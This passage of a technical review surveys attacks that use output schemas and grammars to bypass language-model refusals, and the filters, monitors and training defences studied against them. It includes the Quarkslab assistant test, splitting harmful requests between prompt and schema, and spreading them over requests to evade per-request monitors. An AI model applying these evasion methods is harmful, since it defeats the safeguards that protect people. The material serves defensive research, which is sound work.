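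Anthropic no longer offers zero data retention as a standard option for its strongest models. Its *Covered Models* lists the Fable and Mythos models it has designated since June 2026, starting with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and requires at least 30 days' retention on every platform that offers them. Anthropic says this is because some forms of misuse become detectable only across many requests. Automated systems review the stored data by default. Eligible customers can still get zero data retention for a limited time when they use the Fable models in their own internal applications, and Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check that traffic.

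| Arrangement | Prompts and answers | Schemas |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | In abuse logs for up to 30 days, with exceptions | "System data", with no stated period |
| OpenAI, zero data retention | Not in abuse logs, apart from suspected child abuse images | "System data", with no stated period |
| Anthropic, zero data retention | Not stored after the answer, unless the law or misuse requires it | Cached for up to 24 hours after last use |
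| Anthropic, Covered Models | Stored for at least 30 days | The 30-day rule mentions only prompts and completions |

The last row matters most, because a month of stored prompts and answers is far less useful for finding patterns if the schemas are missing.

### Looking across requests without reading them

A provider that stores nothing can still check each request as it passes. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its existing safety systems evaluate each interaction from zero-data-retention customers on its own, so they can't connect someone's tenth attempt with the first nine. In August 2026 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which it designed to find patterns across related interactions without showing the content to OpenAI staff.

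The content stays in storage the customer controls. Automated systems review it for signs that a single interaction might not show, such as repeated probing of safeguards, coordination between accounts, or an agent that keeps acting after being told to stop. If they find a problem, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who appeals can choose to share the content. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it, rather than the customer, stores the content, encrypted with keys the customer holds.

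Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) described the two rivals as diverging. It added that the system was for eligible enterprise and API customers, so ordinary ChatGPT subscribers would notice no change. The companies' approaches have since become more similar. OpenAI now lists Private Safety Processing in its data documentation, and Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's blog post, dates the start of the rollout to September 22. Anthropic is introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage.

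A system like this could help detect harmful output constraints. A legitimate app tends to send many different messages with a few fixed schemas, whereas someone testing which schema gets past the model's objections would send one bland message with dozens of slightly different schemas. Only a comparison across requests would show that pattern, and only if the schemas are in the record. OpenAI describes the material under review as customer content but elsewhere classes schemas as something else, so it's unclear whether the review includes them. Even without them, the system might detect an account that keeps receiving recipes in reply to a message that never asks for one.

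The design seems better suited to a customer with a few badly behaved users than to a customer that is itself misusing the service, because the customer holds the records and receives the full alert. OpenAI sets technical and operational requirements for the customer's storage, but doesn't explain in its announcement how it would catch a customer that altered or withheld the records.

### The customer's own logs

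OpenAI makes customers who choose Zero Data Retention or Modified Abuse Monitoring responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies. If such a customer's app logs requests in full, that log may be the only complete record of them.

Logs can easily omit the schema because developers usually don't write it themselves. In most of Anthropic's code samples, the developer defines a data type in their own programming language, and Anthropic's software library derives the schema from it and sends it with the request. In several languages, the library also modifies the schema before sending it, because the service doesn't support every rule the developer might have used. A log of the developer's function call would therefore contain the message and the name of the data type, such as "ContactInfo", but none of its fields. If someone later edited the data type, the log wouldn't show which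 version the model had received. Only a record of the request as the library sent it would contain the actual constraint.

Logs can also omit the model's answers. Some errors in Anthropic's Java library include the model's whole answer, and Anthropic advises developers not to log these messages directly if the answer may contain sensitive information. The advice is sensible, but a team that deletes the entire message loses the evidence of what the model wrote along with the private details.

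Filters that a customer adds have a similar weakness. OpenAI's separate moderation service classifies the text a developer submits to it, so a developer who submits only the user's message has built a prompt filter, with the limits already described. Before relying on any guardrail product or logging tool, a customer needs to check which request fields the product or tool receives by default and whether they include the schema.

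### A field test: Quarkslab's support assistant

Documentation can't show how a deployed monitor performs when someone tries to get around it. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes such an attempt by the French security company Quarkslab, which a client had hired to test a customer support assistant before release. The assistant's guardrail was a set of instructions in its system prompt, which applied to the user's question but not to the assistant's answer.

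The team made more than 200 attempts to get the assistant to disclose internal information. The first 129 asked the assistant about itself, and all of them failed. The team then asked for a particular output format instead of information. The first such request failed too, but the next one produced a leak. The team eventually obtained the structure of the system behind the chatbot, its tool calls with their arguments, the output of its safety classifier and internal procedures for support staff, but not the assistant's system prompt.

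El Yadini recommends filtering the output, which he calls the only fix that holds. The case for an output filter is strong here because the operator knew what its own tool results and internal documents looked like, which made the leaked material easy to recognize. A filter that reads the answer also doesn't depend on how the sender phrased the request. But one test isn't enough to show that filtering is the only fix. A developer could also keep the classifier's results and the staff procedures out of the model's reach, so that no requested format could expose them. Output filters also have limits, as the earlier discussion of coded answers showed.

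Unlike the soup request, Quarkslab's test put the request for a format in the prompt, as ordinary text. The team doesn't appear to have supplied a schema, and nothing masked the model's tokens. A prompt filter would have received the whole request, so the equality between detection rate and false positive rate doesn't apply. The guardrail failed because it checked for forbidden subjects, and a format isn't a subject. In both cases, a request about form can change which content comes out, and a check on the question's apparent topic can miss it. That check would have even less information if a schema set the format.

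The failed attempts would have been useful evidence for a log reviewer, since a run of 130 refusals is conspicuous if the log links them. But the team replayed its promising requests in fresh sessions, and a monitor that checked each session separately would have had trouble linking those requests. The assistant's refusals were also presumably ordinary text, so a dashboard of error codes would not have counted them.

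One test of one assistant can't show how common the weakness is. The team didn't know which model the client used. For publication, El Yadini rebuilt the system as a fictional health insurer's assistant running on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model well behind the current frontier. He says the rebuilt version shows the mechanism but not the success rates of the original test.

### Whether people misuse schemas in practice

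A confirmed case of someone getting harmful content from a live service through a schema would be more informative than any of this. Quarkslab's test isn't such a case, because the client had commissioned it and the format request was in the prompt. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes one in its guidance on schemas and retention.

The nearest evidence about real attackers suggests that they use simpler methods. Convective's *AI Guardrails Don't Need to Be Hacked, Just Asked Nicely* reports on an analysis that the security group Cisco Talos published in August 2026, based on prompt logs it had recovered from attackers' own machines. Most of the time the attackers simply claimed to have permission, and the model complied. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or trickery. People who can get what they want by claiming permission have little reason to write a schema, although that could change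 as models become harder to persuade.

The Talos logs came from coding agents and chat models, where the person typing rarely controls the schema, so they provide little evidence about people who send API requests directly. They were also logs of prompts, and a schema-based attack would look harmless in those.

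## Experiments on filters that read the prompt, the schema or both

There are no confirmed cases of misuse to study, so the best measurements of these filters come from researchers who sent harmful requests themselves and counted how many got through. Zhang and colleagues ran the most extensive tests on output constraints. They mainly studied the attacks, but their results also measure how well the monitors work.

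### How the tests worked

The study covers 13 models, of which five are proprietary models from OpenAI and Google, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and eight have downloadable weights. The harmful requests came from five published test sets. The study relies most on AdvBench, which has 520 requests. GPT-4o judged the answers. An attack counted as successful only if it passed every filter in place and the answer contained specific harmful content, so failing to refuse was not enough.

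For comparison, the group also sent the requests as plain prompts. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1.2% of the AdvBench requests and 33.9% of those in another set, SorryBench, so how readily a model refuses depends heavily on the set.

Even the tests without an added filter were subject to any checks that OpenAI and Google ran on such requests, because the group reached the proprietary models through their public APIs. On GPT-4o, openly harmful schemas sent with harmless prompts still succeeded between 96% and 100% of the time, depending on the test set. The documentation did not make clear whether OpenAI checks schemas, but this result suggests that any check it had for that model stopped almost none of these requests.

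The GPT-4o version dates from August 2024, and the group warned OpenAI and Google in early 2025, so the result may no longer hold for openly harmful schemas. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released after the warning, the study gives results only for requests split between prompt and schema. These requests succeeded 92% to 96% of the time without an added filter.

### Filters that read only one part

The prompt filter in the study was JBShield, an academic tool that looks for known attack patterns and for signs in the protected model's internal activity as it reads the prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, JBShield cut the success rate of five kinds of jailbreak prompt to below 1%. When the researchers moved the harmful material into the schema, the success rates ranged from 47.8% to 100% and were identical to the decimal place with and without JBShield. On AdvBench, openly harmful schemas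 succeeded 95.8% to 100% of the time across nine models, and these rates were also the same with and without the filter.

This result is expected in theory, because internal activity that depends only on the prompt is no more informative than the prompt itself. A monitor that read the model's activity during generation would have more information, because the model also processes the text it is forced to produce.

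The schema filter was Llama Guard 3, an eight-billion-parameter guard model from Meta. It reduced the average success of openly harmful schemas from 95.8% to 7.9% across three proprietary models and the five test sets. On AdvBench, Llama Guard caught 97.7% of the schemas, OpenAI's moderation service caught 90.2%, and GPT-4o caught all of them. None of these guards was built for schemas, so a provider could get most of this benefit by also sending the schema to an existing guard.

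Judging by the success rates before and after filtering, Llama Guard missed about 3% of the schemas based on AdvBench but about 17% of those based on SorryBench. GPT-4o often answers SorryBench requests when they are asked directly, so Llama Guard may have classified many of them as acceptable. With the filter in place, requests hidden in a schema often had a lower success rate than direct ones. On HarmBench, another of the sets, the hidden requests succeeded 7% of the time with GPT-4o and the direct ones 26%.

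Because the filter reads the same schema whichever model is used, Zhang and colleagues calculate each model's success rate with a filter by multiplying its success rate without one by the share of requests the filter misses. The results for three models are therefore closer to one test of the filter than to three.

### Filters that read both parts

Schema filters caught few of the requests that were divided between the prompt and the schema. Filters that read both caught between 0.2% and 28.6% of them, and spreading the parts over several requests lowered detection further. The table gives the detection rates on AdvBench, with ranges covering different versions of the divided requests.

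| Harmful part | Filter reads | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI moderation | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the schema | Schema | 97.7% | 90.2% | 100% |
| Divided | Schema | 1.5–6.5% | 0% | 5.3–17.7% |
| Divided | Prompt and schema | 28.6% | 0.2% | 24.2% |
| Divided over several requests | Each request separately | 1.5% | 0% | 5.3% |

The poor results for joint filters matter most, because a joint filter reads both the prompt and the schema and so has everything it needs. Zhang and colleagues say schemas are too complex for language models to check reliably against a prompt, but that can't fully explain the results. As a guard, GPT-4o flagged only 24.2% of the divided requests, yet without a filter it gave harmful answers to 99.8% of them, so it must have understood what they asked for.

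GPT-4o could therefore combine the two parts but mostly didn't when asked for a verdict. Xu's monitors had the same weakness, and more specific instructions helped them, so they might help GPT-4o too. The GPT-4o guard used SelfDefend, a method with a version that asks about the intent behind a request, and Zhang and colleagues say they used its best strategy. Asking about the completed form, as suggested earlier, might work better.

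The study also used old guards, GPT-4o and Llama Guard 3, which both date from 2024. It never used its strongest models, such as GPT-5, as guards. Its detection rates are good evidence that adding the schema to a guard's input isn't enough by itself, but they don't show how well a current model would do as a guard.

### Gaps in the results

The study gives two detection rates for what appears to be the same joint filter. The results table lists 24.2% for GPT-4o, but the text gives 18.5% for SelfDefend, the method GPT-4o was running. The widely quoted 75.8% success rate for divided requests is 100% minus the first figure; using the second, it would be 81.5%. Zhang and colleagues describe 75.8% as the rate against the best joint filter in the study, but Llama Guard caught more, which would put success at about 71%. Joint filtering misses most divided requests on any of these figures, so the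 discrepancy mainly affects the estimated size of the problem.

A comparison with ordinary jailbreak prompts is harder to interpret. With a filter in place, the success rate of the strongest automated method for writing such prompts fell from 96% to 26%, while the rate for divided requests fell only from 99.8% to 75.8%. But part of that gap could come from the filters, because the ordinary prompts were tested against the best available prompt filter and the divided requests against the joint filter. Divided requests are probably harder to catch, but measuring how much harder would require running the same filter on both.

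The most serious omission is the false positive rate, which Zhang and colleagues don't report for any guard, though they mention false positives as a risk. In the earlier example of 1,000,000 honest requests and 100 harmful ones, a schema filter that catches 97.7% of harmful requests would find about 98 of them. If it also flagged 0.1% of honest schemas, reviewers would have 1,000 false alarms to review. At 5%, they would have 50,000, and the filter would be hard to use.

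To test a training method called circuit breakers, the group ran models on 200 ordinary schemas from a public collection. Running the guards on the same schemas would have given a rough false positive rate. The table gives only indirect evidence of that rate. Llama Guard flagged at most 6.5% of the schemas in divided requests, which are meant to look harmless, so its false positive rate on similar honest schemas may be low. However, those schemas aren't a sample of what honest developers send.

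Zhang and colleagues also didn't measure any output filter. They argue that such filters are slow, costly and prone to false positives. Yet their own results suggest that the answers contained plenty of harmful content for an output filter to detect. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the answers to divided requests scored 0.98 out of 1 on a measure that combines success with how convincing and specific the harmful content is.

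### Reading the whole conversation

A filter that checks each request separately can't judge the parts together when a sender spreads them over several requests. The three detection rates in the last row of the table are the same as the schema filter's lowest rates, as one would expect if the joint filter had only a schema to judge. The match is exact, so the study may have reused the earlier figures instead of measuring them again.

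Zhang and colleagues consider it impractical to check the whole history at every turn. The harmful part can arrive at any turn, so a guard would have to reread everything each time. In a conversation of 40 equally long turns, it would read 820 turns in total instead of 40. The guard would also need to handle as much text as the model it protects, up to 128,000 tokens for GPT-4o, and to find a few relevant words in an old message.

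The model already has to read the earlier messages, which weakens the argument that a filter would need too much compute to do the same. The model can combine the parts only if those messages are still in its context when the schema arrives, so a filter that receives the same context has both parts too. The filter can also cache its work on earlier turns, much as the model does. A large guard model would still use a lot of compute, but a provider could limit this by checking the full history only when a new schema appears.

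A check that runs after the answer is sent has more time. OpenAI has since previewed one such check, Private Safety Processing, so at least one provider considers this practical. The preview doesn't include detection rates, and finding suspicious patterns over days is a different task from blocking one answer before it is sent. Still, the preview counts against the broader claim that splitting a request over time defeats all outside monitoring.

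### Scanners for tool schemas

There is more research on the related problem of malicious tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect a model to outside software. The publisher of each MCP tool writes its description and schema, and can plant misleading instructions in them. The schema looks much like an output constraint, but the potential victim is the user whose model adopts the tool.

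Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *COPEX*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, as a guard that reads such schemas. Its instructions didn't name particular attacks. It could scan the user's task, the material from tools, or both. The tool scan checked each schema when the tool was first registered and each response before it reached the guarded model. If the guard blocked a schema, the system removed that tool and the task continued.

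Across eight attacks and four models, the average attack success rate was 80.6% without scanning, 50.6% with the task scan, 53.8% with the tool scan and 41.2% with both. Success rates differed widely between attacks. The table shows four of the eight, averaged over the four models.

| Attack | No scan | Task scan | Tool scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions cause unnecessary calls | 75% | 75% | 75% |
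| Tool descriptions change the user's inputs | 55% | 70% | 50% |
| Schemas don't match what the tools do | 85% | 0% | 0% |
| The server changes its tools after the start | 85% | 40% | 15% |

The first two attacks most resemble a harmful schema, because the misleading words are in the tool descriptions that the guard reads, yet the tool scan barely affected them. It eliminated the third attack, but the task scan did too without reading any schema, so this result isn't evidence that reading schemas helped. Only the fourth row shows a clear advantage for scanning the tools.

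Each percentage comes from only 20 runs. The rise from 55% to 70% in the second row shows how noisy the figures are, because a scan that can only block a task has no obvious way to make an attack more successful. The study also doesn't separate schema scanning from response scanning or measure how many legitimate tools the guard would remove, so it gives neither a detection rate nor a false positive rate for schemas.

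Birhan and colleagues let content through whenever the scanner failed, limited how much text it read, and didn't rescan a schema that changed later. An operator of a filter for output schemas would face the same choices. A length limit is a particular concern when a service accepts very long schemas, as OpenAI's does.

Other studies of tool scanners do report false positives, and their results are a reason to be cautious about reusing existing products. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested a scanner from Cisco that matches fixed patterns in tool descriptions and input schemas. It caught 15.9% of tampered tools and flagged 16.3% of untampered ones, so flagging tools at random would have worked about as well. The scanner missed some tampered tools because their publishers had rephrased the instructions, and others because the publishers had changed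 only the tool's program, which a scanner that reads descriptions can't detect.

A detector trained for another purpose can also fail by flagging harmless text. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026) applied PromptLocate, which looks for instructions planted in ordinary text, to tool descriptions, and the detector flagged every harmless one. Tool descriptions read like instructions, and so do many schema descriptions, such as "List only the ingredients the customer can buy locally." A filter that treats any instruction as suspicious would probably flag a large share of harmless schemas.

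Training classifiers on the kind of text they will read seems to help. *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks* (2026) found that classifiers trained on tool descriptions recognized malicious ones very well, and that no single feature was enough to identify them, so the classifiers had to use the whole description. This is encouraging for anyone who can collect examples of honest and harmful schemas, though someone who knows about the classifier could write descriptions that get past it.

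### Rebuilding a request to find what is hidden

*DOUBTPROBE* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) filters prompts by checking whether they lose content when simplified. One model sorts the request into a structured summary, a second rebuilds the request from the summary alone, and a third compares the rebuilt version with the original to look for missing content. At the same time, a separate check judges the original directly. The system blocks the request if either check finds a problem.

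If two different requests produce the same summary, the rebuilding model can't reliably restore both. For instance, "fill in a form about a dish" fits both the waiters' form for allergens and the cooking app's form for ingredients and method. DoubtProbe still has the original request, so it can compare the rebuilt version with it and treat missing details as a warning sign.

Yin and colleagues tested the system on fixed collections of jailbreak prompts, using the open model Qwen2.5 72B. The average attack success rate fell from 23.7% to 3.3%. The most relevant collection contains 2,600 prompts, most of which hide a request in code or a cipher. The success rate on it fell from 15.2% to 0.1% with the full system, to 0.4% with only rebuilding and comparing, and to 8.7% with only judging the original.

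The comparison was much weaker against prompts that read like normal prose. In one collection of such prompts, 34.2% of attacks succeeded against the comparison and 4.9% against the direct check. Even the full system let through 24.9% of attacks that gave the model a role to play, because a model can summarize a clearly written story without losing anything.

The false positive rate was 2.2% on 805 ordinary instructions and 1.6% on 775 harmless prompts that look suspicious. The average, 1.9%, is low for a research system but would mean 19,000 false alarms per million honest requests. With a different model running the checks, the two rates rose to 6.8% and 2.3%. Attackers who adapted their prompts to the system's responses had success rates between 4% and 22%, higher than the fixed collections suggest.

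Yin and colleagues also ran two of the guards from the schema tests on the same harmless prompts. SelfDefend's average false positive rate was about 4%. Llama Guard 3's was 80.9%, which would make it unusable. That rate is hard to reconcile with the schema tests, where Llama Guard 3 let through more than 93% of the schemas from divided requests. The inputs and setups were different, so neither result can replace a test on harmless schemas.

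DoubtProbe reads only prompt text, and its tests exclude tool use. An operator could give it the schema as well, but it might then flag harmless schemas. Any short summary of a form with hundreds of fields will lose detail, and the comparison could count the missing detail as concealment.

It would also miss some harmful requests that hide nothing, such as the waiters' question about the New Year's Eve dish paired with a form for ingredients and method. A good summary would preserve both parts, so the rebuilt request would match the original and pass the comparison. Only the direct check could stop it, and only if it had the information that the dish was Midnight Soup and the recipe was secret. The approach is therefore promising for requests with a scrambled harmful part, but it doesn't solve the more general problem of combining two plain parts.

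### Separating the words from the structure

*BreakFun* (Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas, 2025) tested whether a schema makes harmful content harder for a guard to recognize. Its jailbreak prompts contain a data structure written as program code. The structure is ordinary text in the prompt, with no constrained decoding, so the guards received all of it.

Their method has a second model copy every sentence and piece of quoted text in the prompt word for word. The model then judges each item separately and flags the whole prompt if any item is harmful. The researchers compared this with a plain request for a safety verdict and with a version that kept the step-by-step reasoning but left out the copying.

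| Guard | Plain verdict | Reasoning without copying | Full method | False positives, borderline prompts | False positives, ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3 12B | 70% | 77% | 100% | 12% | 1% |
| Ministral 8B | 50% | 61% | 91% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62% | 64% | 87% | 3% | 0% |

The first three columns are detection rates, and the last two apply to the full method. Most of the improvement came from copying out the text. The same small models caught far more after doing so, so they could evidently recognize the harmful content, but the surrounding structure had made them less likely to flag it. This fits the gap between how GPT-4o performed as a guard and how it performed as the model answering the request. Llama Guard 4, a purpose-built guard about the same size as the largest of the three models, caught 63% of the same harmful prompts, with no false positives on either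 harmless set.

The copying step should be easy to adapt to real output constraints. JSON has a strict format, so an ordinary program can extract every field name, description and permitted value. This would use less compute than a language model and avoid copying mistakes. It would be most useful for openly harmful schemas, which existing guards already catch fairly well.

The rule for combining the judgments is less suitable. Judging each item separately and blocking the request if any one fails does little against divided requests. To catch those, a guard would need to judge the extracted words together with the prompt.

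False positive rates are also likely to be higher for schemas. Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas present the method as a diagnostic test, not a defense, and they didn't try it on harmless prompts with large schemas, where they expect false positives to be most common. For example, an app that sorts reports of abuse needs a schema whose permitted values name kinds of abuse. Those labels could look much more alarming than the app itself when they are extracted from the schema and judged one at a time.

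## Experiments on keeping refusal possible under a fixed format

When a filter passes a harmful request, the model can still refuse it. Providers train models to do so, and in ordinary conversation the training mostly works. But models learn to refuse in sentences, such as "I can't help with that", and an output constraint may not allow a sentence.

### How a grammar removes refusals

Let $R$ be the set of all refusals and $L$ the set of answers that the grammar permits. Constrained decoding gives every answer outside $L$ a probability of zero, so the chance of a refusal is

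$$P(\text{refusal}) = \sum_{y \in R \cap L} q(y),$$

where $q(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ after masking. If the two sets do not overlap, the sum has no terms and the chance is zero, however strongly the model leaned towards refusing. In the soup table, the model's probability of starting with "Sorry" fell from 64% to nothing because $L$ contained only the names of soups.

*Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (Zhang, Lu and Li, 2026) makes this argument about the grammars of programming languages. (Zhang, Lu and Li are a different group from Zhang and colleagues, who ran the schema tests.) A Python program cannot begin with "I'm sorry, but I can't help", so a decoder that enforces Python's grammar blocks that answer.

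The two sets overlap a little, because Python programs can contain comments, which the computer ignores, and a comment can hold any text, including an apology. The chance is therefore zero only for refusals written the way the model learned to write them. A JSON form with a text field also leaves room for a refusal. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *All "refusal" keys are null, even if refusal is true*, users reported that a model had written "I'm sorry" inside a field of the form while the separate refusal field stayed empty. A form that accepted only a whole number left no room for an apology.

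A format can also make refusals less likely without blocking them. Zhang and colleagues measured next-token probabilities in Phi-3.5-MoE, an open model from Microsoft. The probability that it refused a harmful request was near 100% when asked directly and about half that when asked for JSON. Once a schema forced harmful text into the answer, direct refusals disappeared, though other safe continuations were still likely. The group connects this to earlier research which found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, which a schema can set in advance.

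### A harmful prompt with an innocent grammar

Zhang, Lu and Li sent 502 requests for malicious code to ten models, first as plain prompts and then with a standard Python grammar attached. They did not disguise the requests or tailor the grammar to them. Another language model judged whether each answer was harmful and, as a stricter test, whether the code did what was requested.

| Models | Measure | No grammar | Python grammar |
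|---|---|---|---|
| Five run on the researchers' own machines | Harmful answer | 54.9% | 81.8% |
| Five run on the researchers' own machines | Code does what was asked | 36.6% | 54.6% |
| Five reached through APIs | Harmful answer | 22.0% | 67.4% |
| Five reached through APIs | Code does what was asked | 11.0% | 36.6% |

The locally run models often complied even without a grammar, so the grammar had fewer refusals to remove. The API models were GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and three open-weight models hosted by Fireworks AI, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Attack success rose by about 24 percentage points for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini and about 60 for the three open-weight models, so the average of 67.4% overstates the effect on the two GPT-5 models. The strict measure better reflects the practical danger, because many answers the judge counted as harmful did not contain working malicious code. In a check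 of 100 answers, human reviewers agreed with the judge 87% of the time on harmfulness and 85% on the strict measure.

For a monitor, these requests pose the opposite problem to the soup request. The prompt is openly harmful and the grammar is one that any honest programmer might send, so a schema filter finds nothing, but all the evidence is in the text that a prompt filter reads. Zhang, Lu and Li exclude input filters from their scenario because filters slow a service down and because a developer who releases a model's weights can't control how others run it. The second reason is solid, but the first is weaker because many providers already accept the delay.

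### Why one fixed harmless answer is fragile

Attacks succeeded less often on GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini than on the other API models, partly because these two often wrote `pass` when the grammar ruled out a sentence. `pass` is a valid Python statement that does nothing, so the output is harmless.

The statement is also easy to remove. When Zhang, Lu and Li used a slightly stricter grammar that banned it, attack success on one of the two test sets rose from 55.5% to 70.3% for GPT-5 and from 53.5% to 63.8% for GPT-5 mini. A refusal written as a comment would have the same weakness, because programs run without comments. Whoever writes the grammar can ban any single safe answer they know about, so safe answers need to take many forms. Ideally, a grammar that banned them all would also ban much of the code that a harmful program needs.

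### CodeShield: training a model to write something harmless

Zhang, Lu and Li's defence, CodeShield, trains the model to answer a harmful request with ordinary, unrelated code when it can't refuse in words. They call this honeypot code. In the soup example, this would mean filling in the secret recipe's form with instructions for boiling an egg.

The training uses preferences between pairs of answers. For each harmful prompt, the researchers collected:

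- a refusal in ordinary language
- five harmless programs, picked at random from a public collection
- a harmful program, which they obtained from the model itself by applying a grammar

They then ranked the refusal above each harmless program, and each harmless program above the harmful one. With 2,000 prompts, five harmless programs per prompt and two comparisons per program, this makes 20,000 pairs.

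The method for learning from such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO). It scores an answer $y$ to a prompt $p$ by how much more likely training has made it:

$$s(p, y) = \beta \log \frac{P_{\text{trained}}(y \mid p)}{P_{\text{original}}(y \mid p)},$$

where $\beta$ is a constant that sets the scale. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, training reduces the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(s(p, y^+) - s(p, y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

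At the start of training, both scores are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 1 and training doubles the probability of the harmless program and halves the probability of the harmful one, the scores differ by log 4 and the loss falls to about 0.22.

Ordinary safety training uses the same method but compares refusals only with harmful answers. To see why the second comparison matters, suppose a model gives a refusal, a harmful program or a harmless program with the invented probabilities below, and a grammar then blocks the refusal and rescales the other two probabilities.

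| Model | Refusal | Harmful code | Harmless code | Harmful share once refusals are blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 9% | 1% | 90% |
| After ordinary training | 99% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 90% |
| After CodeShield | 99% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 10% |

The two trained models refuse equally often in conversation. Under the grammar, the output depends only on the ratio of the probabilities of harmful and harmless code. In this example, ordinary training has lowered both probabilities by the same factor, leaving the ratio unchanged. Real training won't lower them so evenly, and token-by-token masking doesn't preserve these ratios exactly, but the experiments show the same pattern. The researchers used the same prompts and training settings for ordinary safety training to isolate the effect of the harmless programs. The next table gives attack success averaged over the two test sets.

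| Model | Python grammar | Original | Ordinary safety training | CodeShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | No | 28.4% | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Yes | 83.1% | 77.4% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 71.9% | 34.3% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 84.3% | 45.5% | 5.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | No | 54.5% | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | 66.7% | 46.6% | 7.9% |

On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, ordinary training gives excellent results without a grammar but loses nearly all of its benefit under one. A developer who tested that model only in conversation would miss this failure. On the other two models, ordinary training helped under a grammar, but much less than CodeShield did. Qwen2.5-7B with CodeShield was safer under the grammar than without it, apparently because it learned to prefer harmless code more reliably than it learned to refuse.

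The researchers also tested a sender who knows about the defence. A second model read each harmless answer and tightened the grammar to exclude it, for up to ten rounds. Across three models and two test sets, attack success ranged from 4.4% to 12.6%. It fell in two of the six cases, rose by one percentage point in another and rose by about five points in the other three. This is a good result, but the test counted only the answer from the final round, and a real sender could keep the best answer from any round.

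The effect of CodeShield training on normal coding varied by model. The share of ordinary programming problems solved on the first attempt went from 68.6% to 66.9% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, from 49.3% to 51.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 53.7% to 46.9% for Llama 3 8B. Zhang, Lu and Li call the effect acceptable, but Llama 3's loss of nearly seven points would matter to anyone using it for programming. Ordinary safety training lowered that model's score even more, so the harmless programs probably didn't cause the drop. The CodeShield training also included 40,000 general coding tasks to protect the models' skills, and scores would presumably have been lower without them.

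Tests on ordinary programming problems don't measure what happens to honest people whose requests look suspicious. A security engineer who asks for a program to test a company's own defences might get unrelated code that parses correctly and contains no sign of a refusal. A plain refusal would be less confusing and easier to find in a log, where this honeypot code looks like an ordinary mistake by the model.

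CodeShield has not been tested on the requests that prompt filters miss. Its training prompts were openly harmful, so a model might not apply what it learned to a prompt like "Fill in the form." paired with a harmful schema. Training also cannot change forced text, so a model could apply that training only in the free fields that follow.

### Multiple-choice questions with no way to decline

A list of permitted answers is a much tighter constraint than a programming language, and it may leave no harmless answer. In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how models behave when every choice is harmful. They wrote 300 harmful how-to questions in Chinese, each with four harmful answers, translated them into English and gave them to 14 models.

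The prompt listed the choices, but no decoder enforced them, so the models could always have written out a refusal. The study therefore measures how much the appearance of a fixed format weakens refusals, separately from the effect of any token mask.

The effect was large for many models. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1.0% of the Chinese questions when they were open-ended, and to 31.0% when it had to choose an option and explain why. DeepSeek V3.2 went from 0% to 72.3%. GPT-5 reached only 1.7% and Claude Sonnet 4 only 5.7%. A bare letter such as "B" didn't count as a harmful answer, so the increase came from models that endorsed or explained a harmful choice. On a stricter measure that required practical detail, the average across all models rose from 4.7% to 53.4%.

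Further tests on GPT-4o suggest that the answer options caused most of the harmful answers. Removing the request for an explanation barely changed the model's rate of harmful answers, while removing the four options reduced it from 31.0% to 8.7%. In another test, the researchers kept the harmful questions but made the options harmless. Four models that had given detailed harmful answers to 27% to 71% of the questions then did so for at most 2%. Harmless options give a model something safe to choose, much as CodeShield does with code.

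The simplest remedy was a fifth option, "I refuse to answer". The table shows its effect on the English questions.

| Model | Four harmful options | With a refusal option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.0% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 64.7% |

The stronger models usually chose the refusal option, but Llama 3.1 8B chose it in only 2.0% of cases. In another 33.3%, Llama ignored the list and refused in its own words. A decoder that enforced the list would have blocked those refusals, so the 64.7% in the table might have been higher.

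Training worked better for Llama. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned it on 210 harmful multiple-choice questions paired with refusals and 210 harmless questions in the same format. On 60 new harmful questions, the rate of harmful answers fell from 65.0% to 0%. The model refused none of 60 harmless questions, and its accuracy on them rose from 86.7% to 93.3%. In an earlier attempt without the harmless examples, the model learned to refuse multiple-choice questions in general. With 60 test questions, a result of zero is still compatible with a true rate of about 5%.

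Chen and colleagues tested a refusal option and extra training on the easier questions, but did not report whether either would help against the harder ones written by language models. On those questions, which were only in Chinese, the share of harmful answers rose to as much as 99.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 82.7% for GPT-5. GPT-5 did worst on the questions it had written itself.

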